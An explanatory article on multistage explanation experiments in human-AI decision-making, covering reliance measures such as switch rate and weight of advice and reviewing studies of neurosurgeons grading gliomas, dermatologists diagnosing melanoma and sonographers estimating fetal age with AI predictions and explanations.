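# Multistage explanation protocols and what they show about reliance on AI

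## How a multistage explanation experiment works

A multistage explanation protocol is an experiment on how people use advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A participant decides about a case alone, then sees the AI's proposed answer, and then an explanation of that answer, and may revise the decision at each step. The explanation may be a heatmap over an image, a few similar past cases, or a paragraph of written reasoning. In ordinary use, people usually see the answer and the explanation together, so if they change their minds, it is unclear which of the two caused the change. The protocol presents them one at a time to try to separate their effects.

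Take an invented case. A sonographer looks at an ultrasound image of a fetal head and estimates that the pregnancy is 180 days along. That is stage 1. At stage 2 the same image comes back with the AI's estimate, 200 days, and no reasons, and the sonographer revises to 195. At stage 3 the screen adds an explanation: older scans from pregnancies of known age, with boxes around the regions that the AI matched to the new image. The sonographer settles on 197. (The task is a real one. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, put 65 such images before ten clinicians at three stages, though their model gave two-week ranges and not a single figure.)

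Researchers subtract each stage's result from the next stage's. Stage 2 minus stage 1 is 15 days, which is meant to be the effect of the prediction alone. Stage 3 minus stage 2 is 2 days, which is meant to be what the explanation adds. Researchers can do the same with anything they record at every stage, such as accuracy or confidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded both while people solved visual puzzles, because an explanation could make people more confident in an answer without making it more accurate.

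A multistage experiment compares each participant's answers on the same case, so differences in skill between people and in difficulty between cases cancel out. This lets researchers work with small samples. Nicolson and colleagues had ten clinicians, and Cohen and colleagues had 27 puzzle solvers. When Cohen and colleagues later compared kinds of support in a separate-group trial, where each person gets one kind at random, they recruited 100 people. The drawback of the multistage design is that the explanation always comes last, after the participant has already dealt with the same case twice.

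### Judges and advisors

Psychologists built most of this procedure to study advice between people. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced what researchers now call the judge-advisor system. A "judge" is responsible for a decision, and an "advisor" offers an opinion on it. In the usual version, the judge commits to an answer, hears the advice and answers again.

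*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) applies this procedure to numerical estimates. Thirty students estimated the dates of fifteen historical events, such as the year the Suez Canal opened. They then answered all the questions again, with their first estimate shown on screen next to one from an earlier respondent. On average the students moved 27% of the way towards the advice. In Yaniv's sample question, where the student's estimate is 1905 and the advisor's is 1830, that would mean a final answer of about 1885. The students had no good reason to move so little, since the advisors were slightly more accurate than they were (an average error of about 50 years, against 56). Even these small shifts reduced the students' average error to 45 years. Yaniv reports that Harvey and Fischer (1997) had found shifts of 20 to 30%. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger,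 2000) had already named the pattern egocentric discounting, meaning that people give less weight to an opinion because it is not their own.

Yaniv's explanation of the discount matters here. People can call up the evidence behind their own estimate, but they cannot see the evidence behind the advisor's, so their own looks better supported. If that is right, then showing people the advisor's reasons should make them move further. Yaniv's advisors supplied only a number, so the date experiment could not test this. A third stage with an explanation can, at least in principle. (It could also go the other way, of course. Reasons that look bad should make people move less.)

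Experiments on AI adopted the judge-advisor design, with the machine as the advisor. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, date the surge of such studies to around 2020. The design is now close to standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI when they should, and in 20 of them participants decided before seeing the advice. The typical study stops after one revision, while a multistage explanation protocol continues to a second. The design assumes that what the person thought can be clearly separated from what the AI contributed. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that this separation is not possible in a long conversation with a chatbot, because the influence builds up over many turns, so staged results apply most directly to tools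 that issue one recommendation per case.

### Same case now, same case later, new cases

"No AI, then prediction, then explanation" can describe three quite different experiments, depending on which cases the participant sees at each step.

In an immediate-revision design, participants see all the information about one case before moving to the next. In Cohen and colleagues' version, participants picked the missing panel of a puzzle and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's pick and could change both their answer and their rating, and could change both again after seeing the explanation. Nothing else happens between the answers, so forgetting or practice on other cases cannot explain a revision. But participants know what they just answered. Some will stick to it for consistency, and others may take the repeated question as a hint that something is wrong with their answer.

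A delayed-revisit design brings the same cases back on another day. The clinicians in Nicolson and colleagues' study reviewed all 65 images first without AI, then with predictions, and then with explanations added, waiting at least 24 hours between rounds. This delay, called a washout, is meant to let people forget the cases and their earlier answers, but how much they forget in a day is unknown unless someone measures it. The delay also adds a source of error. People often give different estimates for the same image on different days, with or without AI, and subtracting the earlier estimate from the later one counts that variation as an effect of whatever the screen showed on the second day.

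In a new-case design, participants judge one set of cases alone, a different set with the AI's predictions, and a third with predictions and explanations. Because no case repeats, participants have no earlier answer to remember or defend, but the researcher also can't measure how their answer to a given case changed. The researcher instead compares averages across the sets, which must be equally hard or rotated so that each set is used in each condition for some participants. If the explanations always come last, their effect is still mixed with the effect of practice. This is not strictly a multistage protocol, since nobody revises a decision after seeing the explanation. The design measures how well people do with explanations, rather than how far an explanation moves someone who has already seen the AI's answer.

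### Trust, reliance and the rates

Trust is an attitude, roughly the belief that the system will help in a situation where a person could be let down. Researchers measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is behaviour, the degree to which a person's decision follows the AI, and researchers measure it from the decisions people make.

Trust and reliance can easily diverge. Ibrahim and colleagues list reasons for relying on a system that have little to do with trusting it, such as saving time or cutting workload. A person who thinks well of a system can also overrule it on a case they feel sure about. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, measured both trust and reliance in 300 people and found only a weak correlation. So an experiment showing that explanations raised trust does not by itself show that they changed anybody's decisions.

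For decisions with a fixed set of options, the simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of decisions that match the AI's prediction. But people often would have made the same decision without the AI. Suppose someone would match the AI on 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases without seeing its predictions, and matches it on 85 after seeing them. The agreement rate is 85%, but the AI changed only 15 of their answers.

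The switch rate deals with this by counting only initial disagreements. The person initially disagreed with the AI in 30 decisions and changed to its answer in 15 of them, so the switch rate is 50%. Definitions vary. Spillner and colleagues also divide by the number of disagreements, but Raees and Papangelis describe a "switch fraction" that divides by all decisions, which would be 15% here. Both measures require a first decision made before the person sees the AI's answer, so neither can be calculated in an experiment that shows the answer straight away.

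Neither rate takes any account of whether the AI was right. Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. With a first decision on record, researchers can sort the disagreements more finely, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does with a scheme from earlier work:

| First decision | AI's answer | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
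| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changes to the AI's | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changes to the AI's | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Incorrect self-reliance, a form of underreliance |

The table leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* notes, these cases can't show whether the person relied on the AI.

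Many studies use an older, broader definition of overreliance, which includes people who were wrong on their own, saw the AI make the same mistake and kept their answer. Under the narrower definition used in the table, this behaviour is not evidence for or against overreliance. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each definition, so two papers can report different levels of overreliance from identical behaviour. Numerical estimates are harder to classify because they are rarely exactly right or wrong, so some researchers check whether the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the person's.

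### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the AI's estimate that the person moves:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person did not change their estimate, 0.5 means they moved halfway to the AI's number, and 1 means they adopted it. A negative weight means they moved away from the AI's number, and a weight above 1 means they moved past it.

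The sonographer's initial estimate differs from the AI's by 200 − 180 = 20 days. The weight is (195 − 180) / 20 = 0.75 after the prediction and (197 − 180) / 20 = 0.85 after the explanation. In the staged design, the increase of 0.10 counts as the effect of the explanation.

The weight of 0.10 depends on the choice of baseline. It measures the sonographer's 2-day move at stage 3 against the initial 20-day gap from the AI's estimate. Only 5 days of that gap remained after stage 2, and measured against those 5 days, the weight is 0.40. Both figures are correct, but 0.10 makes it look as if the explanation had almost no effect. When a prediction has already moved people most of the way to the AI's estimate, an explanation has little room to move them further.

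The weight also doesn't measure whether moving made the estimate more accurate. The weights are 0.75 and 0.85 whatever the true age was. If it was 198 days, the sonographer's error shrank from 18 days to 3 and then to 1, but if it was 186, the error grew from 6 days to 9 and then to 11.

The formula is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the AI's, because small revisions then produce large changes in the weight. If the two estimates are equal, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If the sonographer's first estimate had been 198, a revision to 199 would give a weight of 0.5 and a revision to 197 would give −0.5, though either could be chance variation of one day. When the gap is 20 days, a one-day revision changes the weight by only 0.05.

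Researchers handle this problem in different ways. Nicolson and colleagues dropped every case in which the clinician's first estimate lay within a week of the model's. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an experiment in which people revised forecasts after seeing a recommendation, excluded gaps below five units and also raised negative weights to 0 and lowered weights above 1 to 1. Limiting the weights in this way can make random variation look like reliance on the AI. If a person ignores the AI but their estimate shifts randomly by a day in either direction, their average weight should be zero. With the 198-day estimate above, the limits turn weights of −0.5 and 0.5 into 0 and 0.5, which raises the average to 0.25.

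The alternative is to use regression to estimate one weight from all the cases together, so that cases with large gaps count for more. *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena* (Rebholz, Biella and Hutter, 2024) proposes a method of this kind because of the measurement problems with ratios. In the forecasting experiment, switching from the ratio to a pooled regression raised the estimated weight on a human expert's advice from 0.44 to 0.55, and the weight on the participant's personal AI from 0.41 to 0.55.

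Dropping the close cases also loses information, because people do use advice that agrees with them. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) had 27 students estimate the distances between European capitals, then gave them advice that differed from their own estimates by 5 to 75%. When the advice was closest, the students kept their estimate about 80% of the time, which gives the advice a weight of zero. But close advice raised their confidence the most, because they took it as confirmation. Something similar could easily happen at stage 3 of an explanation experiment, where most people's estimates are already close to the AI's answer, and a study that records only estimates would miss it.

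Even if the measurement is sound and the sonographer's weight did rise by 0.10, the explanation may not be the cause. Between answering 195 and answering 197, the sonographer saw an explanation and had to answer a third time. People asked to reconsider may move further towards a number they have already partly accepted, even without an explanation. A study with only the three stages can't separate the two effects, because it doesn't record what the sonographer would have answered at stage 3 without the explanation.

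## Brain tumour grading: three judgments on the same scan

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024), Jin, Fatehi and colleagues used these three stages in a study of 35 neurosurgeons in Canada. The study had no re-ask control, a comparison group that answers a third time without seeing an explanation. But the team published results for every surgeon and every scan, so readers can see which decisions changed and in which direction.

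The surgeons read MRI scans of patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, and decided whether each tumour was a glioblastoma (grade IV, the most aggressive) or a grade II or III glioma. The correct answers came from laboratory examination of the tumour tissue. Of the 25 scans, 18 showed glioblastomas, so a surgeon who gave that answer every time would have scored 72%. The AI, a neural network the team had trained on 239 other scans, was right on 22 of the 25, or 88%. The surgeons saw its test results before they started.

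Each surgeon gave all three judgments on one scan before moving to the next. After the second judgment, the surgeon said whether they wanted to see the AI's explanation, saw it regardless of their answer, and then gave a final grade. The explanation was a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the regions that mattered most to the prediction. The team collected the data online between October 2021 and February 2022. The whole survey took 30 to 40 minutes, which leaves at most about a minute and a half per scan for all three judgments.

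### Choosing the heatmap

Different methods of computing a heatmap can give very different pictures for the same prediction. Jin and colleagues compared 16 methods and picked SmoothGrad. It makes many copies of a scan, adds a little random noise to each, and measures how strongly each point in each copy affects the model's output. It then averages the results.

They chose it with a removal test. They blanked out the part of each scan that a heatmap ranked as most important, then the next most important part, and so on, and recorded how fast the model's accuracy fell. If the heatmap has found what the model really uses, accuracy should fall faster than it does when the same amount of image disappears in random order. The score is the difference between the areas under the two accuracy curves:

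score = area under the random-removal curve − area under the heatmap-removal curve

A score of 0 means the heatmap ranks regions no better than chance, and the maximum is 1. SmoothGrad scored 0.33, the highest of the 16.

That makes SmoothGrad the best of the 16 methods for this model on this test, but this is a fairly weak reason to recommend it. Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, ran the same test on five versions of a glioma model that differed only in their random starting values. SmoothGrad averaged 0.48, slightly behind four other methods. On a second task, finding torn cartilage in knee scans, it scored −0.05, and none of the other methods did noticeably better than chance either. They concluded that none of the 16 was fit for clinical use. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on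 a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, had reached much the same conclusion for glioma scans, in a study that included ratings from six neurosurgeons.

Later evidence is more favourable to SmoothGrad. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) used about 45,000 brain scans to train models on quantities whose source in the brain was known, such as the volume of a single structure. Any highlighting outside that structure was a mistake. SmoothGrad was consistently accurate, while the popular GradCAM method often missed the right region. These models did not grade tumours, so the result doesn't show that the heatmaps the surgeons saw were accurate, but it does suggest that the tumour-grading team had not picked an obviously bad method.

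### Accuracy at each stage

| | Alone | After the prediction | After the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 35 surgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Average of the 29 who finished | 82.2% | 85.8% | 86.3% |

The first row is the published result. The gain from the prediction was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the further gain after the heatmap was not (p = 0.35, after correction for three comparisons). Between the second and third judgments, 8 surgeons became more accurate, 3 became less accurate, and the accuracy of 24 did not change.

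A non-significant result is not evidence that the heatmap had no effect, particularly in this study. Jin and colleagues calculated a target of 13 surgeons from a pilot study in which the prediction had a very large effect. They recruited well over 13, but they had not planned the sample to detect an effect as small as the one a heatmap might add.

The second row, derived from the results for individual surgeons, shows a smaller benefit from the prediction. Six surgeons dropped out early, and the published average gives a surgeon who finished two scans the same weight as one who finished 25. Two of the six finished two scans, graded a third alone, and left before seeing the AI's answer. Both got the third scan wrong, and it counts in their first score (two out of three) but not in their later ones (two out of two). Each therefore appears to improve from 67% to 100%, though neither changed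 an answer. These two apparent improvements account for 1.9 of the 5.2 points by which the average rose. The benefit of the prediction is still clear without them, since 15 of the other surgeons improved and only 2 got worse, but 3 to 4 points is a better estimate of its size.

Jin and colleagues found no good evidence that the surgeons' average exceeded the AI's 88.0%, either after they saw the AI's prediction (p = 0.59) or after they saw the heatmap (p = 0.33). The 29 surgeons who finished ended up slightly below the AI.

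Jin and colleagues also excluded anyone who scored 55% or less alone, to remove people who were guessing or could not read the scans. This rule is lenient for someone who read all 25 scans but close to arbitrary for someone who left after two, who would be excluded for a single mistake. It also removes the people with the most room to improve, so it probably makes the prediction look less useful than it was for survey takers as a whole.

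### Which decisions changed

The surgeons completed all three judgments 759 times. Sorting these by who was right gives a more detailed picture than the averages:

| | Alone | After the prediction | After the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon and AI both right | 576 | 612 | 616 |
| Surgeon wrong, AI right | 94 | 58 | 54 |
| Surgeon right, AI wrong | 50 | 42 | 43 |
| Surgeon and AI both wrong | 39 | 47 | 46 |

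After seeing the prediction, surgeons changed 44 decisions, 36 for the better and 8 for the worse. All 44 were among the 144 cases where the surgeon and the AI had disagreed, so the switch rate was 31%.

The surgeons also switched to the AI's grade more often when it was right (36 of 94 disagreements, or 38%) than when it was wrong (8 of 50, or 16%). They did so without seeing any explanation, presumably because they were more confident about the scans they had graded correctly.

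Seniority mattered too. Attending surgeons, who have completed their training, switched in 7 of 44 disagreements, against 37 of 100 for residents and fellows.

After seeing the heatmap, surgeons changed 13 decisions, 9 for the better and 4 for the worse. Eight of the 13 changes were switches to the AI's answer, out of 100 cases where surgeons had still disagreed with it, a switch rate of 8%. Six of those 8 switches were correct.

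The 31% and 8% rates don't show how persuasive the heatmap was compared with the prediction, because the remaining 100 disagreements were harder to change. In these, the surgeon had already seen the AI's answer and rejected it. Some of the 8 switches might also have happened without the heatmap, and there was no re-ask control to check this. Jin and colleagues also worry that surgeons may have been reluctant to change an answer they had already given twice. They suggest showing the explanation first to some participants and the prediction first to others.

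What the counts do support is a rough ceiling. Even if the heatmap caused every one of the 13 changes, it altered 1.7% of the decisions. The missing control would be a much bigger problem if the third stage had produced a large gain, because then it would matter a great deal how much of that gain came from being asked again. (A heatmap could in theory have held back changes that a plain third question would have produced, but nothing in the results points that way.)

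The other 5 changes are odd because the surgeon already agreed with the AI, then moved away from its answer after seeing the heatmap. Three of these changes were correct and two were incorrect. Perhaps the heatmap highlighted an irrelevant part of the brain and undermined the surgeon's confidence. Some surgeons who had just switched to the AI's answer may also have reconsidered and switched back. The published totals are consistent with both explanations.

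The study has very little evidence on whether explanations help doctors catch the AI's mistakes, which is what doctors would most want them for. The AI was wrong on only three scans. On one of them, all 29 surgeons who graded it agreed with the AI at every stage, and this scan accounts for 29 of the 39 cases in which surgeon and AI were both wrong at the start. Jin and colleagues suspect that the scan's official label may be wrong, because the tumour has the typical features of a glioblastoma on MRI but the label gives it a lower grade. They reran the main tests with the label reversed and reached the same conclusions.

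On each of the two remaining scans, 25 of 30 surgeons were right on their own, and 21 were right after seeing the AI's mistaken prediction. After they saw the heatmap, the number rose to 23 on one scan and fell to 20 on the other. These results can't establish whether heatmaps help surgeons notice the AI's errors.

### Who wanted an explanation

Before each heatmap appeared, the surgeon said whether they wanted to see it. Twenty-three of the 35 surgeons asked for it on fewer than 30% of their scans, including 5 who never asked. Seven asked on more than 70%, including 3 who asked every time. One resident asked for all 25 heatmaps and rated every one 10 out of 10 for agreement with their own clinical judgment, but their score stayed at 88% through all three stages.

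Surgeons were more likely to ask for an explanation when the AI had disagreed with them (p < 0.001). Requests peaked at 77% on a glioblastoma that most surgeons had mistaken for a lower-grade tumour. Of the 31 surgeons who graded that scan, 6 were right on their own, 11 after seeing the AI's prediction and 13 after seeing the heatmap.

Since everyone saw every heatmap, the third-stage result averages over many cases in which the surgeon had just said they had no use for one. If a hospital system showed heatmaps only on request, surgeons would probably change their answers more often per heatmap viewed. That would not prove its heatmaps more persuasive, because surgeons would request them more often in cases of disagreement, which are nearly the only cases where there is an answer to change.

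The team also asked about trust at three points, and 29 surgeons answered each time. On a scale from 0 to 10, average trust in the AI was 5.3 before the surgeons knew anything about it, 6.7 after they saw its test results, and 6.6 after they had used it on the scans. Only the first change was significant. With use, the standard deviation grew from 1.7 to 2.7, as some surgeons came to trust the AI more and others less. Willingness to use the AI in practice rose from 4.1 to 5.1, then fell to 4.6. The surgeons gave their last trust rating after seeing both predictions and heatmaps, so we can't tell from it how the heatmaps alone affected trust.

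### Why the heatmaps did not help

Five surgeons gave interviews, and their main complaint was that a heatmap marks a place without identifying what is there. One called the heatmaps "just pretty, but they didn't explain anything". This surgeon had tried to work out whether a red patch stood for dead tissue at the centre of the tumour, but dropped the idea because a larger area of dead tissue elsewhere had no colour on it. The surgeon wanted reasoning like that of a radiologist, who names features such as swelling, multiple tumours or pressure on the surrounding brain and explains how each one affects the diagnosis. Other surgeons were puzzled by highlights well outside the tumour.

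Another surgeon said that after a disagreement they first checked the heatmap for anything they had missed. If it showed something new, they reconsidered and often changed their answer. If it marked features they had already considered, they usually kept their own grade, since the AI had apparently used the same evidence and reached a different conclusion. On this account, a heatmap changes a decision mainly when the surgeon has overlooked something, such as a small second tumour, which several of the five surgeons interviewed said heatmaps were good at showing. That would fit the small number of changes, although five interviews can't establish how the other 30 surgeons worked.

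Jin and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps failed because they gave no reasons or descriptions that could help a doctor spot a wrong prediction. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it, because nobody saw a heatmap with a written description.

A second possible reason is that the heatmaps contained almost no information about whether the AI was right. Several of the interviewed surgeons treated a sensible-looking heatmap as a sign that they could believe the prediction, and a strange one as a warning. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) cautions that a plausible heatmap is not evidence that a model relies on the tumour. In their 2022 evaluation, Jin, Li and colleagues tested the surgeons' rule more directly by scoring how well each heatmap matched the tumour, giving more weight to the types of MRI image that mattered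 most to the model. For SmoothGrad, the median score was 0.39 whether the model was right or wrong.

The surgeons' ratings in the 2024 study were only slightly more informative. They scored each heatmap from 0 to 10 for how well it matched their clinical judgment. The heatmaps for the AI's two clear mistakes averaged 4.1 and 5.1, below the overall average of 6.1. But the two lowest scores, 3.1 and 3.9, went to heatmaps for correct predictions, so a surgeon who overruled the AI starting with the lowest-rated heatmaps would have rejected two correct predictions before catching a mistake.

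## Melanoma and fetal age: stages days or weeks apart

In Jin and colleagues' study, neurosurgeons judged each scan three times in quick succession, and the heatmaps marked a location without identifying what was there. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment on skin cancer, with at least two weeks between stages and explanations that named the features behind each diagnosis.

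Participants looked at magnified photographs of skin lesions and classified each as a melanoma, the cancer behind most skin cancer deaths, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. The 116 people who finished were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and one nurse consultant. Each judged 15 images without AI between July and October 2022, again with the AI's diagnosis in November, and a third time with the diagnosis and an explanation in December. The researchers told them how accurate the AI was, but not that the lesions were the same each time. Withholding this should have removed most of the pressure to be consistent, though the images always came in the same order and some people may have recognised them.

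The explanations came directly from how the AI reached its diagnosis. Fourteen dermatologists had marked known features, such as grey patterns or unusually thick lines, on 3,611 images of lesions whose diagnosis they knew. Chanda and colleagues trained a network to detect those features, and it diagnosed melanoma whenever it found at least two typical of the disease. At stage 3 the clinicians read which features the AI had found and whether the evidence for each was strong or weak, and saw an outline around the relevant part of the lesion. (The dermatologists advising the team had rejected coloured heatmaps because the colour hid the lesion.) Stage 3 therefore added information about the AI's certainty as well as its reasons, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

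At stage 1, the participants had picked features from the same list themselves. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the overlap between a clinician's features and the AI's averaged 0.27, compared with 0.28 between two clinicians looking at the same lesion. Both overlaps were low, but the AI's reasons resembled a clinician's about as closely as another clinician's did.

### Diagnoses and operations

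In their preprint, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023) broke the results down by type of lesion and by treatment. Participants chose between melanoma, a mole to leave in place, and a mole to cut out anyway, so both the diagnosis and the decision to operate can be scored.

| | Alone | With the prediction | With the explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanomas diagnosed as melanoma | 59.6% | 63.9% | 67.9% |
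| Moles diagnosed as moles | 72.8% | 80.8% | 78.6% |
| Melanomas the clinician would remove | 74.5% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| Moles the clinician would leave in place | 57.6% | 48.8% | 46.0% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rows below it. The prediction raised it by 6.1 points (P < 0.0001, among the 109 people with comparable results at stage 1). The explanation raised it by another 0.9 points, which was not significant (P = 0.34). Between stages 2 and 3, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same. With 116 people, this null result is much more informative than the one from the neurosurgeons. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the P value, runs from roughly 1 point worse to 3 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely. The clinicians also remained well below the AI, which had a balanced accuracy of 81% on the set of images from which the clinicians' images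 were drawn.

The comparison between stages 1 and 2 is complicated by a difference in tasks. At stage 1, participants also had to choose features and outline them on the image, which took up to half an hour for the 15 lesions. The later stages dropped that task, and the researchers expected stage 2 to take 10 to 12 minutes. Stages 2 and 3 were much more alike, so this problem doesn't affect the comparison between them, which isolates the effect of the explanation.

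The explanation seems to have made people readier to diagnose melanoma. They caught 4 points more of the melanomas and misdiagnosed 2 points more of the moles. But nearly all the extra melanomas were lesions they would have removed anyway. The share of melanomas they wanted to cut out barely moved, from 90.3% to 90.5%, while the share of moles they were content to leave fell from 48.8% to 46.0%. Judged by what would have happened to the patients, the explanation achieved nothing measurable and may have led to a few more unnecessary operations. (The preprint has no significance tests for these rows, and a fall of under 3 points could be chance.)

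The wording of the explanations might have contributed. The AI's most common reason for calling a lesion a mole was "melanoma simulator", a label for moles that resemble melanomas. One of the dermatologists who prepared the training images had applied it to most of the moles, and the network learned to do the same. A cautious doctor who reads that a mole looks like a melanoma could easily decide to remove it. This is a guess, since nobody tested different wordings, but Chanda and colleagues report that many participants disagreed with the label.

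The clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often. The rate rose from 77.1% to 79.5% (P = 0.009), which on 15 images is about one extra match for every three clinicians. On images where the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, but this rise was not significant (confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9 points). The results show no sign that naming the features helped clinicians catch the AI's mistakes, which is what the neurosurgeons had hoped a description would do.

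### How much confidence and trust rose

Chanda and colleagues report that the explanation raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the AI by 17.5% (both P < 0.0001). The changes look much smaller on the ten-point rating scales. Average confidence was 6.66 when clinicians worked alone, 7.52 with the AI's prediction and 7.78 with the explanation. Average trust rose from 6.72 with the prediction to 6.96 with the explanation. From prediction to explanation, both averages rose by about 3.5%.

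The larger figures appear to be averages of the percentage change on each image, which are biased upwards. If a clinician's trust goes from 4 to 8 on one image and from 8 to 4 on another, the average rating stays at 6, but the percentage changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25%. People's ratings of the same image will vary like this over two weeks whether or not anyone shows them an explanation.

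The P values are also questionable, because Chanda and colleagues tested 1,714 pairs of ratings as if they were independent, although 116 people had each supplied about 15. Part of the rise in trust may also reflect the rise in agreement. Trust averaged 7.55 when the clinician's diagnosis matched the AI's and 4.80 when it didn't, so 2.4 extra matches per hundred would alone account for about 0.07 of the total rise of 0.24. A small increase in both confidence and trust is still the most natural reading of the data, but it is smaller than "17.5%" suggests.

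### The image that appeared twice

The melanoma study checked consistency by showing each clinician's third image again as the thirteenth, without telling participants which image was repeated. If a clinician calls a photograph a melanoma and then, ten images later and with no AI involved, calls the same photograph a mole, the reversal is noise. The frequency of such reversals would indicate how many changes between stages to expect from noise alone.

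Chanda and colleagues write that they used the repeated image to measure this variability, but they don't report the result in the article. Other researchers could calculate it, because the data are public and the two images are identical, according to the notes to *HAM10000 expert-annotated explanations and pseudonymized reader study data*. The estimate would be reasonably precise. If a fifth of the 113 people who completed stage 1 reversed themselves, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 27%. The estimate would probably understate the inconsistency between stages, because people remember more after ten minutes than after two weeks.

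### A follow-up in which accuracy rose

In a second experiment by the same group, the explanation did come with a significant gain. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) dropped the unaided stage. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 lesions with the AI's prediction, then diagnosed the same lesions at least two weeks later with the prediction and an explanation. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The average gain was a little under half an image per dermatologist.

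Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why they found an effect this time. The AI was more accurate (86.5% on its test images, against 81% before). Participants only had to diagnose, without also rating their confidence and trust. The screen showed only the explanation in which the AI was most confident, whereas the earlier system listed every feature it found, including doubtful ones. All of these reasons are plausible, but the two experiments differed in all of them at once, so their effects can't be separated. The difference in results may also need no special explanation, since a gain of 2.8 points is near the upper end of what the 2024 results allow, and chance could easily produce the difference between 2.8 and 0.9 points with samples of this size.

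The 2025 experiment can't establish that the explanation caused the gain, because every dermatologist saw the plain prediction first and the explanation second, and nobody looked at the lesions a second time without an explanation. Chanda and colleagues accept that the first viewing may have influenced the second, but they think the influence was small, because radiologists in earlier studies had poor memory for images they had already seen. However, even a dermatologist who had forgotten every lesion would have practised working with this AI on 16 cases, and might be quicker to accept its diagnosis or more attentive the second time.

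The experiment was mainly designed to track where the dermatologists looked, using webcams for 51 of them and a dedicated device for the other 25. With the plain prediction, their eyes rested on an average of 14.2 points per image when they agreed with the AI and 19.6 when they disagreed. With the explanation, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Some of the increase with the explanation must come from having more on the screen to look at. The dermatologists looked at more points when they disagreed with the AI, which fits with the neurosurgeons mostly wanting explanations when the AI had contradicted them.

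The two melanoma experiments had different results on who benefits from explanations. In 2024, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin under magnification) gained slightly more from the explanation, with a correlation of 0.2, and the group who rarely used dermoscopy became less accurate. In 2025, there was no correlation with experience. Both findings could be right, because the 2024 study measured experience by how regularly people used dermoscopy and the 2025 study by how many years they had been dermatologists. A correlation of 0.2 would still be too weak to help much in choosing who should see explanations.

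### Fetal age: explaining by resemblance

The explanations in Nicolson and colleagues' study of fetal ultrasound compared each scan with small parts of the model's training images, which the model stores as prototypes. The model scores how closely regions of a new scan resemble each prototype, then weights the scores and adds them up to choose one of 13 age ranges, most of them two weeks wide. At stage 3, the clinicians saw the prototypes that had contributed most, with boxes and heatmaps marking the matching regions. The instructions described this as "this looks like that". Four prototypes accounted for about 80% of the model's reasoning on average, so these explanations, unlike many heatmaps, covered most of what had produced the prediction.

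Nine of the ten participants were sonographers and the tenth was a trainee obstetrician. Sonographers usually date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus and looking the measurement up on a growth chart, but here all the participants had to estimate the age by eye. Their average error was 23.5 days, against 9.4 days for the model, so they had good reason to follow its estimates.

| | Alone | With the prediction | With the explanation too | P value, last step |
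|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days | 0.6 |
| Agreement rate | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 | 0.014 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.45 |

An estimate counted as agreeing if it fell inside the model's predicted range. Both weights of advice use the unaided estimate as the starting point. As with the tumours and the melanomas, most of the improvement came at the prediction stage. If anything, trust fell, and after the experiment the participants were also less comfortable with using such a tool in their own practice (3.5 out of 5, down from 4.3).

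The ten participants may not have studied the explanations closely. They spent an average of 17.2 seconds per image at stage 2 and 19.6 at stage 3, a difference that was not significant. An extra two or three seconds is not long to compare a scan with several others, although practice may have sped up the rest of the task and left more time for the comparison. None of the participants had used heatmaps to analyse images before. One complained that the boxes and heatmaps "often bore no relationship to the test image", sometimes marking the back of the skull and sometimes the front.

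### Ten clinicians, ten responses

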